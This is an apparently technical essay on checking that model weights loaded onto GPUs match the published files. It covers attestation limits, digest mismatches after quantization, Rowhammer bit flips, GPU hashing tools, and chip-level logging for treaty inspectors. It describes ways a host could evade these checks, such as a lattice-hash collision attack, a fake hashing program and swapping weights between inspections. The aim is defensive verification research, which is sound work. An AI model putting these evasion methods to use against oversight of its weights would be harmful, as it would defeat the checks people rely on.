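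Hashing the same 59 GiB with SHA-256 would take one core about 40 seconds, at the 1.6 GB/s assumed throughout. That would add little to the default load time, but it is nearly five times as long as the fastest load. Five cores could keep up with the fastest loader.

With several GPUs, encryption may not slow the load. Each GPU has its own encrypted session, so eight of them could together receive about 80 GB/s if the loader kept them all busy. Storage that delivers 10 GB/s would still be the bottleneck for Kimi K2, which would load in the same 55 seconds as without encryption. The weights then stay in GPU memory, so they go through the slow encrypted transfer only once.

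Newer hardware is meant to work without the staging buffer. The virtual machine first checks the GPU's identity and firmware, then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the traffic on the bus. The processor no longer has to encrypt the weights in software or make an extra copy. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have versions of this, but software support has been slower to arrive. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux first supported the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026, while NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Both 2026 benchmarks used a later driver, 595, and still measured staged transfers, so their Blackwell figures don't measure the direct link's speed.

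The direct link might also let the GPU write to the verified copy in private memory, which a GPU reading through a staging buffer cannot access. The customer would then have to trust the GPU's firmware even before the weights leave the CPU.

### What a GPU's attestation covers

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode can produce its own signed attestation. Gu and colleagues found that this attestation contains a block identifying the driver and firmware versions and 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the records.

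According to NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction*, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after startup, settings during operation, and the small programs that the driver loads into the GPU's internal processors. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the even shorter result that a customer receives, with fields such as the driver version, the firmware version, and whether the measurements match.

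None of these is a digest of the weights. The "runtime states" in NVIDIA's list can't include one, because NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for each driver and firmware version, and that set has to match whether the GPU holds Kimi K2, a different model or nothing. The attestation also normally happens before the weights are loaded, since the virtual machine checks the GPU before it lets programs use it.

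The measurements can show a customer that a GPU memory channel is disabled, but not that a weight is wrong. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue working. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that this repair changes the GPU's measurements, so attestation fails with older drivers that don't recognize the change.

Large models also need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode does not encrypt this link, but Blackwell's does, which reduced the link's bandwidth by about 10 to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. On a B300 system, software on the host controls the switches between the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that no attestation includes this software or the switches' routing tables, which matters when one GPU receives its weights from another.

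### One matrix on eight GPUs

Even if every transfer is perfect, the bytes in GPU memory usually differ from those in the file. A loader may convert the weights to a number type that the GPU handles better, or quantize them to save memory. It divides large tensors among several GPUs and copies small ones to all of them. It may also join neighboring matrices, add padding, or reorder the numbers so that a fast GPU program can read them in long contiguous runs.

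The tensor `layers.10.k_proj` of Qwen3-32B, from the safetensors example, has 1,024 rows of 5,120 weights each and takes up 10,485,760 bytes in BF16. Suppose a server splits this tensor among eight GPUs and quantizes it to 8 bits while loading it.

Each GPU gets 128 rows, or 655,360 weights. For each row, the loader finds the largest weight, ignoring signs, and computes a scale *s*. It then replaces every weight *w* in the row with a whole number *q*:

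*s* = max |*w*| / 127,  *q* = round(*w* / *s*).

If the largest weight in a row is 127/1,024, or about 0.124, then *s* is 1/1,024. A weight of 0.03125 becomes 32. In hexadecimal, the file stores this weight as the two bytes 00 3D, and the GPU stores it as the single byte 20. The GPU also stores the row's scale, which takes 4 bytes.

| Stage | Bytes on each GPU | Which file digest could still match? |
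|---|---|---|
| Whole tensor, as in the file | 10,485,760 | The tensor's digest |
| One eighth of the rows | 1,310,720 | Only a digest of that eighth |
| Quantized to 8 bits, with scales | 655,872 | None |
| Reordered for a fast GPU program | 655,872 or more | None |

No GPU holds data that would produce the tensor's published digest. Recombining the eight parts wouldn't produce it either, because they total only 5,246,976 bytes, about half the original size. If the loader simply divided the matrix by rows, a publisher could still provide a digest for each eighth, since each would be one continuous run of the file. If it divided by columns, each GPU would get 1,280 bytes of every 10,240-byte row, and its share would be scattered through the file.

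The original bytes can't be recovered from the GPU either. The next larger BF16 number after 0.03125 is about 0.03149, which the file stores as 01 3D. Dividing it by the scale gives 32.25, which also rounds to 32. Two files that differ only in which of these two values they store for this weight have unrelated digests but produce identical bytes on the GPU. A digest of the loaded weights would therefore identify the numbers the model is using, but not the exact file they came from.

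### Trusting the code that made the bytes

Since the file's digest can't match the bytes in GPU memory, the customer has to accept instead that the server read the file's bytes and processed them with the measured code. dm-verity or a checking loader supports the first part of that claim. The launch measurement supports the second part if it covers the kernel, the driver and the exact version of the inference server.

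The measurement must also cover the server's settings. The same copy of vLLM can load the same file at 16 or 8 bits, depending on one option in its start command, and the model may give different answers at each precision. Tinfoil's measured configuration includes this command.

This claim assumes that the code works correctly. If a bug makes the loader skip a tensor or apply the wrong scale, the file check passes and the measurements match, but the loaded model is wrong. An auditor can catch many such bugs by loading the model once with the same code and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. That test would not detect a transfer error on one particular machine.

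Another option is to keep a separate set of reference digests for each layout. Someone loads the published files on a trusted machine, converts them in the usual way, and hashes each GPU's share. Other servers can hash their shares and compare the results with these digests, though the GPU would have to do the hashing or send the weights back to the CPU to be hashed there.

This works only if the conversion produces exactly the same bytes every time. The reference has to fix the loader's version, the number and type of GPUs, the precision and the rounding rule. The scales in the example are reproducible because finding the largest weight in a row gives the same result in any order. Some quantization methods instead choose scales by running sample text through the model and averaging the results. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last bits of the sum, which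 can cause a weight to round to a different integer.

Memory placement can also differ, so the hash should take the tensors in a fixed order rather than read GPU memory from start to finish, and padding should have a fixed value. A server may time several GPU programs at startup and keep the fastest, and each program may need a different arrangement of the weights. Asad and Grunseid warn that CUDA's usual timers are unreliable in confidential mode and can return negative times. An operator who wants reproducible layouts should therefore choose one program in advance.

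The number of reference values grows quickly but stays manageable. A publisher that supports two types of GPU, groups of four or eight, and two precisions has eight layouts with 48 shares between them. It is simpler to publish weights already converted, like FlashBoot's saved images, so that the load can be a plain copy.

### Memory errors and induced bit flips

A correct load shows only that the bytes in GPU memory were right at that moment. Bits in memory occasionally flip by accident, and the effect depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of the BF16 weight 0.03125 changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 10<sup>37</sup>, which can ruin every answer. A flip does less damage in the 8-bit version, where the worst case changes the stored integer from 32 to −96 and the weight it represents from about 0.03 to −0.09.

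Attackers can also cause bit flips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that cells in neighboring rows lose their charge. GPUHammer, which researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated in 2025, did this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. A single flip in the exponent of one weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In 2026, the attacks GDDRHammer and GeForge flipped bits in the tables that control access to GPU memory. This is more dangerous for weights because it can let an attacker write to any address and choose the new values.

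These attacks worked on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, and the attacker had to run a program on the victim's GPU. The Toronto researchers saw no bit flips on an A100, a server GPU with a different kind of memory. If a confidential server doesn't share its GPUs, outsiders can't run such a program unless they get their own code into the virtual machine.

Error-correcting memory is the main defense. It stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, and the usual type can correct one flipped bit per group and detect two. If three or more flip, it may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit. NVIDIA's server GPUs normally have error correction turned on, while on cards like the A6000 the operator may have to enable it. Error correction doesn't protect against a program that overwrites a weight, because the GPU computes new check bits for the new value.

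### Weights that leave the GPU and come back

A server that offers more models than its GPUs can hold has to swap models in and out of GPU memory. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because loading each model in confidential mode requires encryption.

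That gives operators a reason to choose the fastest way to reload, which may not be the safest. If the server keeps the idle model in the virtual machine's private memory, the host can't change it. If the server reads the original files again, dm-verity checks them again. But if the server writes the converted weights to a scratch disk to avoid repeating the conversion, no published digest covers that copy, so the server has to hash the weights before writing them and keep the digest in private memory to check the next load.

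Snapshots raise the same problem. Some operators save a server's whole state after startup, including its GPU memory, and restore it when they need another copy. The restored server never opens the weight files, so checks on those files don't run. The snapshot needs its own digest, which should also cover the saved program, because altered code could skip every later check. The digest must also come from a trusted source, or a host could restore a genuine snapshot that contains old weights.

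Some servers replace weights while running. Training systems like INTELLECT-2's do this, and an ordinary server may accept new LoRA adapters through a management interface. An update changes neither the launch measurement nor the GPU's attestation, so anyone who can reach the interface could load different weights and the attestation would still verify. The operator can turn the interface off in the measured configuration. If updates are necessary, they need the same kind of signed list and recorded digest as the weekly adapters in the fs-verity example.

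### One digest for every answer

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which several parties who don't trust one another, or the server's operator, send private data to a language model. The model runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU in confidential mode. Each party can get a signed statement that a particular model produced a particular answer from particular inputs. All of the system's statements about its model depend on a single check.

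The system hashes the weights once, at startup, with SHA-256. It then includes the result in the statement for every answer:

statement = Sign(Hash(instructions, inputs, model measurement, output), nonce).

The inputs enter the formula as digests, so they stay private. The nonce is a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so the server cannot reuse an old statement.

Duddu and He had a good reason to hash only once. Measuring the weights took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while generating an answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. Hashing again for each answer would have made answers take 20 to 30 times as long. If the weights used 16 bits each, the measurement ran at less than 0.3 GB/s, and at that speed Kimi K2 would have taken more than half an hour.

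A fresh nonce shows the signature is new, but the digest inside may be days old. The digest identifies the model behind an answer only if the program loaded the same copy it hashed, converted it correctly, and has kept it unchanged in GPU memory since then. Duddu and He are stricter about private inputs. Their program hashes the copy in protected memory and, if the data is too large to stay there, checks it on every read.

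The assumption about weights is reasonable for the system they tested. They chose models small enough to fit on one GPU together with the model that screens the answers, so nothing had to be swapped out. A server that swaps models, restores snapshots or accepts updates would have to measure the weights again each time.

To save more time, the hardware can attest a signing key once, and the virtual machine can keep that key in its memory and sign its statements with it. An attacker who took over the program after startup could replace the weights and use the key to keep signing the original digest. A new hardware attestation for every answer would not reveal the replacement, because the processor measured the program at launch and would report the same values.

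## Can the GPU hash the weights it holds?

A GPU can quickly hash the weights in its own memory and send back only a 32-byte digest. This works even for weights that arrive through GPUDirect Storage or from another server's GPU, which a check on the CPU would miss. But the digest is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it, and on an ordinary server the host chooses that program.

### How Sentry divides the work

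In *Sentry*, Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University present a software library that hashes a model after it has loaded into GPU memory. It uses two GPU programs. The first divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes each one in its own thread, one of the many thousands of small tasks a GPU runs at once. The second combines the resulting digests in a Merkle tree. Each of its threads hashes two neighboring digests into one, and a group of 512 threads reduces 1,024 digests to one. The library repeats the second program until a single root hash remains.

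The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupies 8,623 MB, or about a million blocks. The first run of the second program produces about a thousand digests, and two more runs produce the root hash. The method needs this many blocks to be fast, because a single GPU thread is much slower than a CPU core. A 35 MB adapter has only about 4,300 blocks and would leave most of the GPU idle.

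PyTorch, which most developers use to run models, keeps each tensor in one continuous stretch of GPU memory but may scatter the tensors widely. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this. The table shows how much extra GPU memory each one needs for GPT2-XL and would need, in proportion, for Kimi K2.

| Layout | Method | Extra memory, GPT2-XL | Extra memory, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Copies all tensors into one buffer and hashes the buffer | 8,623 MB | 554 GB |
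| Per layer | Builds a separate tree for each tensor, then combines the roots | 54 MB | 3.5 GB |
| In place | Hashes all tensors together where they are, using a table of their addresses | 54 MB | 3.5 GB |

Hashing a copied layout is only slightly slower than hashing in place, because a GPU copies data within its own memory very quickly. But the copy needs as much free memory as the model occupies, which a server for a very large model is unlikely to have.

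The per-layer layout is usually the slowest, especially for models with many small tensors. The image classifier ResNet152 took longer to hash than VGG19, another classifier. ResNet152 has fewer than half as many weights, but they are spread over 932 layers instead of 38. The per-layer layout does, however, give a separate digest for each layer.

The three layouts generally give different root hashes for the same weights. In the copied layout, a block can contain the end of one tensor and the start of the next, while the other two start a new block for every tensor. A reference value must therefore specify the layout as well as the hash function. The type of GPU doesn't matter, since Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four NVIDIA GPU models. Weights that a server converts while loading still need their own reference values.

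### Adding digests together

Sentry can also combine block digests by lattice hashing, which adds them instead of building a tree. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) explains the method, which the company uses to check that copies of a database still agree. Lattice hashing cuts each digest into 16-bit numbers and adds the numbers in matching positions. Totals wrap around at 65,536, so 40,000 plus 30,000 gives 4,464.

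If a publisher changes block *i*, the new total is

new total = old total − *h*(*i*, old block) + *h*(*i*, new block),

where *h* is the hash of a block together with its index. Nobody has to store a tree or rehash the other blocks.

Addition gives the same result in any order, so a GPU can add the digests of small layers while it is still hashing large ones. This made the per-layer version of lattice hashing 5 to 41% faster. The index prevents an attacker from swapping two blocks unnoticed, as the positions do in PAL\*M's multiset hash.

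Repeated blocks are a second reason to include the index. The documentation of another implementation, listed on Rust Digger, warns that anyone can produce a collision by adding the same input 65,536 times, because every position then wraps around to its starting value. With Sentry's block size and no indices, adding 512 MiB of identical blocks would not change the digest.

Gan and Ghodsi write that Sentry includes the block index, but their pseudocode for the faster per-layer version adds only the layer number. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would not detect two blocks swapped within a layer, so an auditor should check the actual code.

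A more serious problem is that Sentry's digest is only 64 bytes (512 bits), while Facebook's version produces 2 KB (16,384 bits). An ordinary 512-bit hash would be very secure, but sums of digests are easier to attack. Wagner's *A Generalized Birthday Problem* shows how to find inputs whose digests add up to a chosen total.

Applied to weights, the attack would start from a model that the attacker has already altered. The attacker prepares many variants of each of a million or more blocks, perhaps by changing the lowest bits of some weights, which hardly affects the model's answers. The task is then to choose one variant of each block so that the digests add up to the reference value. Wagner's method merges the lists of variants in pairs and keeps only combinations that already match in some of the bits. It then merges the results in the same way until all the bits match. With enough blocks,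 this takes about

2<sup>2√*n*</sup>

steps for an *n*-bit digest. For 512 bits that is about 2<sup>45</sup>, which a small group of GPUs could probably manage. For Facebook's 16,384 bits it is 2<sup>256</sup>, which is out of reach.

Wagner used the method to break a proposed checksum for network disks, which added 256-bit digests of numbered blocks. Matching a chosen digest with a 128-block message took about 2<sup>40</sup> steps. He concludes that such sums need well over 1,600 bits for even moderate security. Sentry's Merkle trees don't have this weakness, so they are the safer choice for weights.

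### What the speedups compare

*Sentry*'s headline result is that the GPU hashed a model up to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The model was GPT2-XL, hashed in place with SHA3 on an RTX A6000 workstation card. With SHA-256, the GPU was at most 52.4 times as fast, on an A100 server GPU. With lattice hashing, it was up to 500 times as fast as a CPU version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote themselves.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast the CPU hashes. Processors have special instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA3, so the SHA3 baseline was much slower. Gan and Ghodsi report that the CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. If the 26 seconds is for SHA3, the GPU hashed the model in about a tenth of a second, at roughly 90 GB/s. For SHA-256, a core at the test machine's 4.5 GHz should hash about 2 GB/s, which would put the A100 at roughly 100 GB/s. The GPU speeds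 are therefore probably similar, even though the ratios differ by a factor of five.

The baseline also hashed the model as a single stream, as Sigstore's tool does by default, so it used only one core of a 64-core processor. A Merkle tree would have let it use the other cores too. In principle, 52 cores could match the A100's SHA-256 result if main memory supplied the data fast enough. Much of the GPU's measured advantage therefore comes from the tree.

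The GPU still has two advantages: the weights are already in its memory, and it is otherwise idle until the server starts answering requests. If eight GPUs each hashed their share of Kimi K2 at 100 GB/s, they would finish in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the 16-core processor in the earlier examples. This estimate is an extrapolation from a model one sixty-fourth the size.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to work with GPUDirect Storage, but their test machine ran it in a compatibility mode that passes the data through CPU memory. Hashing should work the same way with direct transfers, because it starts only after the data has reached the GPU. The tests don't show how fast the whole load would be with direct transfers.

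### Does the digest cover names and shapes?

PyTorch keeps a loaded model as a dictionary that maps each tensor's name to its data. Sentry's algorithms go through this dictionary in order and hash the data, but not the names, number types or shapes.

An attacker could swap the names of two equally large matrices in a weight file. Sentry would detect the swap if it takes tensors in the order the model's program lists them, because each matrix would then appear in the other's place and the root hash would change. If it takes them in the order of the file, the root hash would stay the same.

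Hashing after loading can reveal some changes that a digest of the file's data would miss. If someone relabels a BF16 tensor as F16, a loader that converts it back to BF16 will write different bytes to GPU memory, and the digest of that memory won't match. If the loader instead keeps the bytes and the wrong label, the digest will still match. It will also match if the tensor's shape changes but its bytes stay in the same order.

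With a digest for every layer, Sentry's signed file for ResNet152 is 294 KB, or about 316 bytes per layer. A publisher could add each tensor's name, type and shape with little overhead, and the verifier would then have to compare them with the loaded model.

### Intel's proposal and its second read

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the weights on the same GPU that will run the model, inside a boundary that Intel's TDX protects. They argue that this removes the gap between check and use, because the data no longer has to move between processors after the check.

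Their printed Python code doesn't achieve this. It loads a model in these steps:

1. The loader opens the weight file, reads all of it into CPU memory, and passes the data to a GPU program that computes a SHA-384 digest.
2. If the check reports success, the loader calls PyTorch's load function with the name of the file.
3. PyTorch opens the file again and reads the weights into CPU memory. The server still has to copy them to the GPU.

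The GPU hashes one copy of the weights and the model uses another, which leaves the same gap as a separate checking program. PyTorch can load a model from memory, so passing it the bytes already read for hashing would avoid a second read. Hashing the tensors after they reach the GPU, as Sentry does, would also cover the final copy.

The code's other flaw is that the checking function marks the model as verified as soon as it has computed the digest, without comparing the digest with anything. It checks signatures only if the caller chooses to supply the signers' keys. The listing shows only the main methods, so the full program may do more, but the printed version accepts every file by default.

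For models too large for one GPU's memory, Spoczynski and Melara suggest loading one piece at a time, hashing it and then freeing the memory for the next. This gives a correct digest of everything that passed through the GPU. But the server has to load the pieces again to run the model, and the weights it loads then could differ from the ones it hashed. To avoid this, each GPU should hash the share of the weights it will keep.

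Spoczynski and Melara state that their method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte and cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That would mean a speed of more than 1,000 GB/s, about ten times the speed estimated here for Sentry on an A100. They give no measured times for a particular model and GPU. Their loader would also have to send the data to the GPU first, which alone would take 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at the 32 GB/s they give for the link.

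The printed GPU code also gets most of its speed from hashing many inputs at once. To compute an ordinary SHA-384 digest of one large file, the GPU would still have to process the file sequentially, which GPUs do slowly. Spoczynski and Melara describe a Merkle tree that would solve this problem, but the printed loader requests a single digest of the whole file.

### Who vouches for the hashing program?

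Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running Sentry is honest and wants to know whether someone tampered with the model in transit. That is reasonable for a company checking its own download, but a customer who distrusts the provider has no reason to believe a digest just because a GPU computed it.

A dishonest provider could replace the hashing program with one that returns the published digest. To prevent this, the customer could send a random number that the program must include in the hash of every block, so the provider can't prepare the answer in advance. Someone with a trusted copy of the weights would then have to compute the expected answer for each new number. The provider could still run the genuine program on genuine weights in one part of GPU memory while the model used different weights in another. It could also load the genuine weights for the test and remove them afterward.

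A confidential GPU prevents the host from doing any of this. The attested virtual machine sends the hashing program to the GPU over an encrypted channel and receives the digest the same way. The virtual machine's launch measurement covers the hashing program, and the GPU's attestation covers the firmware that runs it. Gan and Ghodsi mention confidential GPUs as a promising addition but did not test Sentry on one. Confidential mode slows transfers to the GPU much more than work within its memory, so the hashing speed should be about the same.

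GPU hashing doesn't remove the need to trust the measured code, because the software in the virtual machine still selects which part of GPU memory to hash. A malicious inference server could hash one set of tensors and use another to answer requests, so an auditor would need to confirm that the server hashes the same tensors it uses.

Hashing the weights on the GPU does protect against mistakes in the loading code and against later damage. With reference values for the final layout, it would catch a loader that skipped a tensor or applied the wrong scale. It would also work for weights restored from a snapshot or copied from another server. The server could repeat the check while running. If hashing Kimi K2 takes 0.7 seconds, an hourly check would use about 0.02% of the GPUs' time. It would find most flipped bits that error correction had missed, though the model might have used them for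 up to an hour by then.

### Proving which program runs by timing it

Before confidential GPUs were available, researchers looked for a way to trust a GPU program without special hardware in the GPU. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues built *SAGE* (2022), a system for the A100 that relies on precise timing. Its verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, in an SGX enclave, which is a small protected area of an Intel processor.

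The verifier sends the GPU a program and a set of random numbers. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from those numbers and reading the code in an unpredictable order. It keeps the whole GPU busy, so an attacker has no spare capacity. An altered program could still produce the right checksum by consulting a clean copy of the code, but the extra steps would take time. The verifier therefore accepts only a correct answer that arrives within a strict time limit.

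Once the verifier trusts this program, it has the program compute a SHA-256 digest of the code the user wants to run. If the digest is correct, the trusted program starts that code directly, so nobody can substitute other code. The user's code could be a program that hashes weights.

The time limit is tight. The genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction that did nothing, the test detected the change, but the minimum time was 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

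The program in that test also lacked a planned defense, which was to rewrite some of its own instructions as it ran. This is meant to stop an attacker from running a modified copy while checksumming the original. With it, the program used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which leaves room for an attacker to add instructions. A further change restored full use, but the verifier's processor then needed up to 39 minutes to compute the expected checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues considered impractical.

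SAGE would also be hard to use on a model server. The verifier has to repeat the test before each program the user runs, because the guarantee ends when the previous one finishes, but an inference server runs many separate GPU programs for every word it produces. The user has to trust the GPU's driver and the software that sends it commands. Developers would also need to write a new, highly optimized checksum program for each type of GPU.

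### Chips that report digests of their weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes putting the hashing program in the chip's firmware, where the server's owner couldn't easily change it. The aim is to let governments verify that companies follow agreed rules on training large models.

At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage and hash them. It would keep the digest in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to the inspectors' server. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each pause. The inspectors could later ask for the stored weights, check them against the digest, and test whether the training the company described could have produced them.

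Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a chip records its weights once every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%. Shavit calculates that for an owner with 100,000 H100 GPUs, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. The chips would have to run only firmware signed by the manufacturer and block downgrades to versions that lack the logging. Inspectors would also look for physical tampering, since an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections.

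Shavit considers inference an especially simple case. A training run changes the weights constantly, so inspectors have to retrace part of the run to check whether a digest is plausible. A model server's weights stay the same, so inspectors could compare each chip's digest with a reference value for its share of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists on-chip logging of weights as an option, with a short digest that the chip would ideally sign. It rates the feasibility as medium and gives an estimated development time of one to five years.

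Different programs store weights in different places in memory, so the firmware would have to know where they are. Otherwise an owner could keep the approved weights in the region that the firmware hashes and run another model from elsewhere in memory. Shavit suggests that the chip could also record the compiled program, so that inspectors can work out later which memory the program used for weights. Alternatively, the chip could run only programs that a trusted server has signed after checking that they keep the weights in a fixed region.
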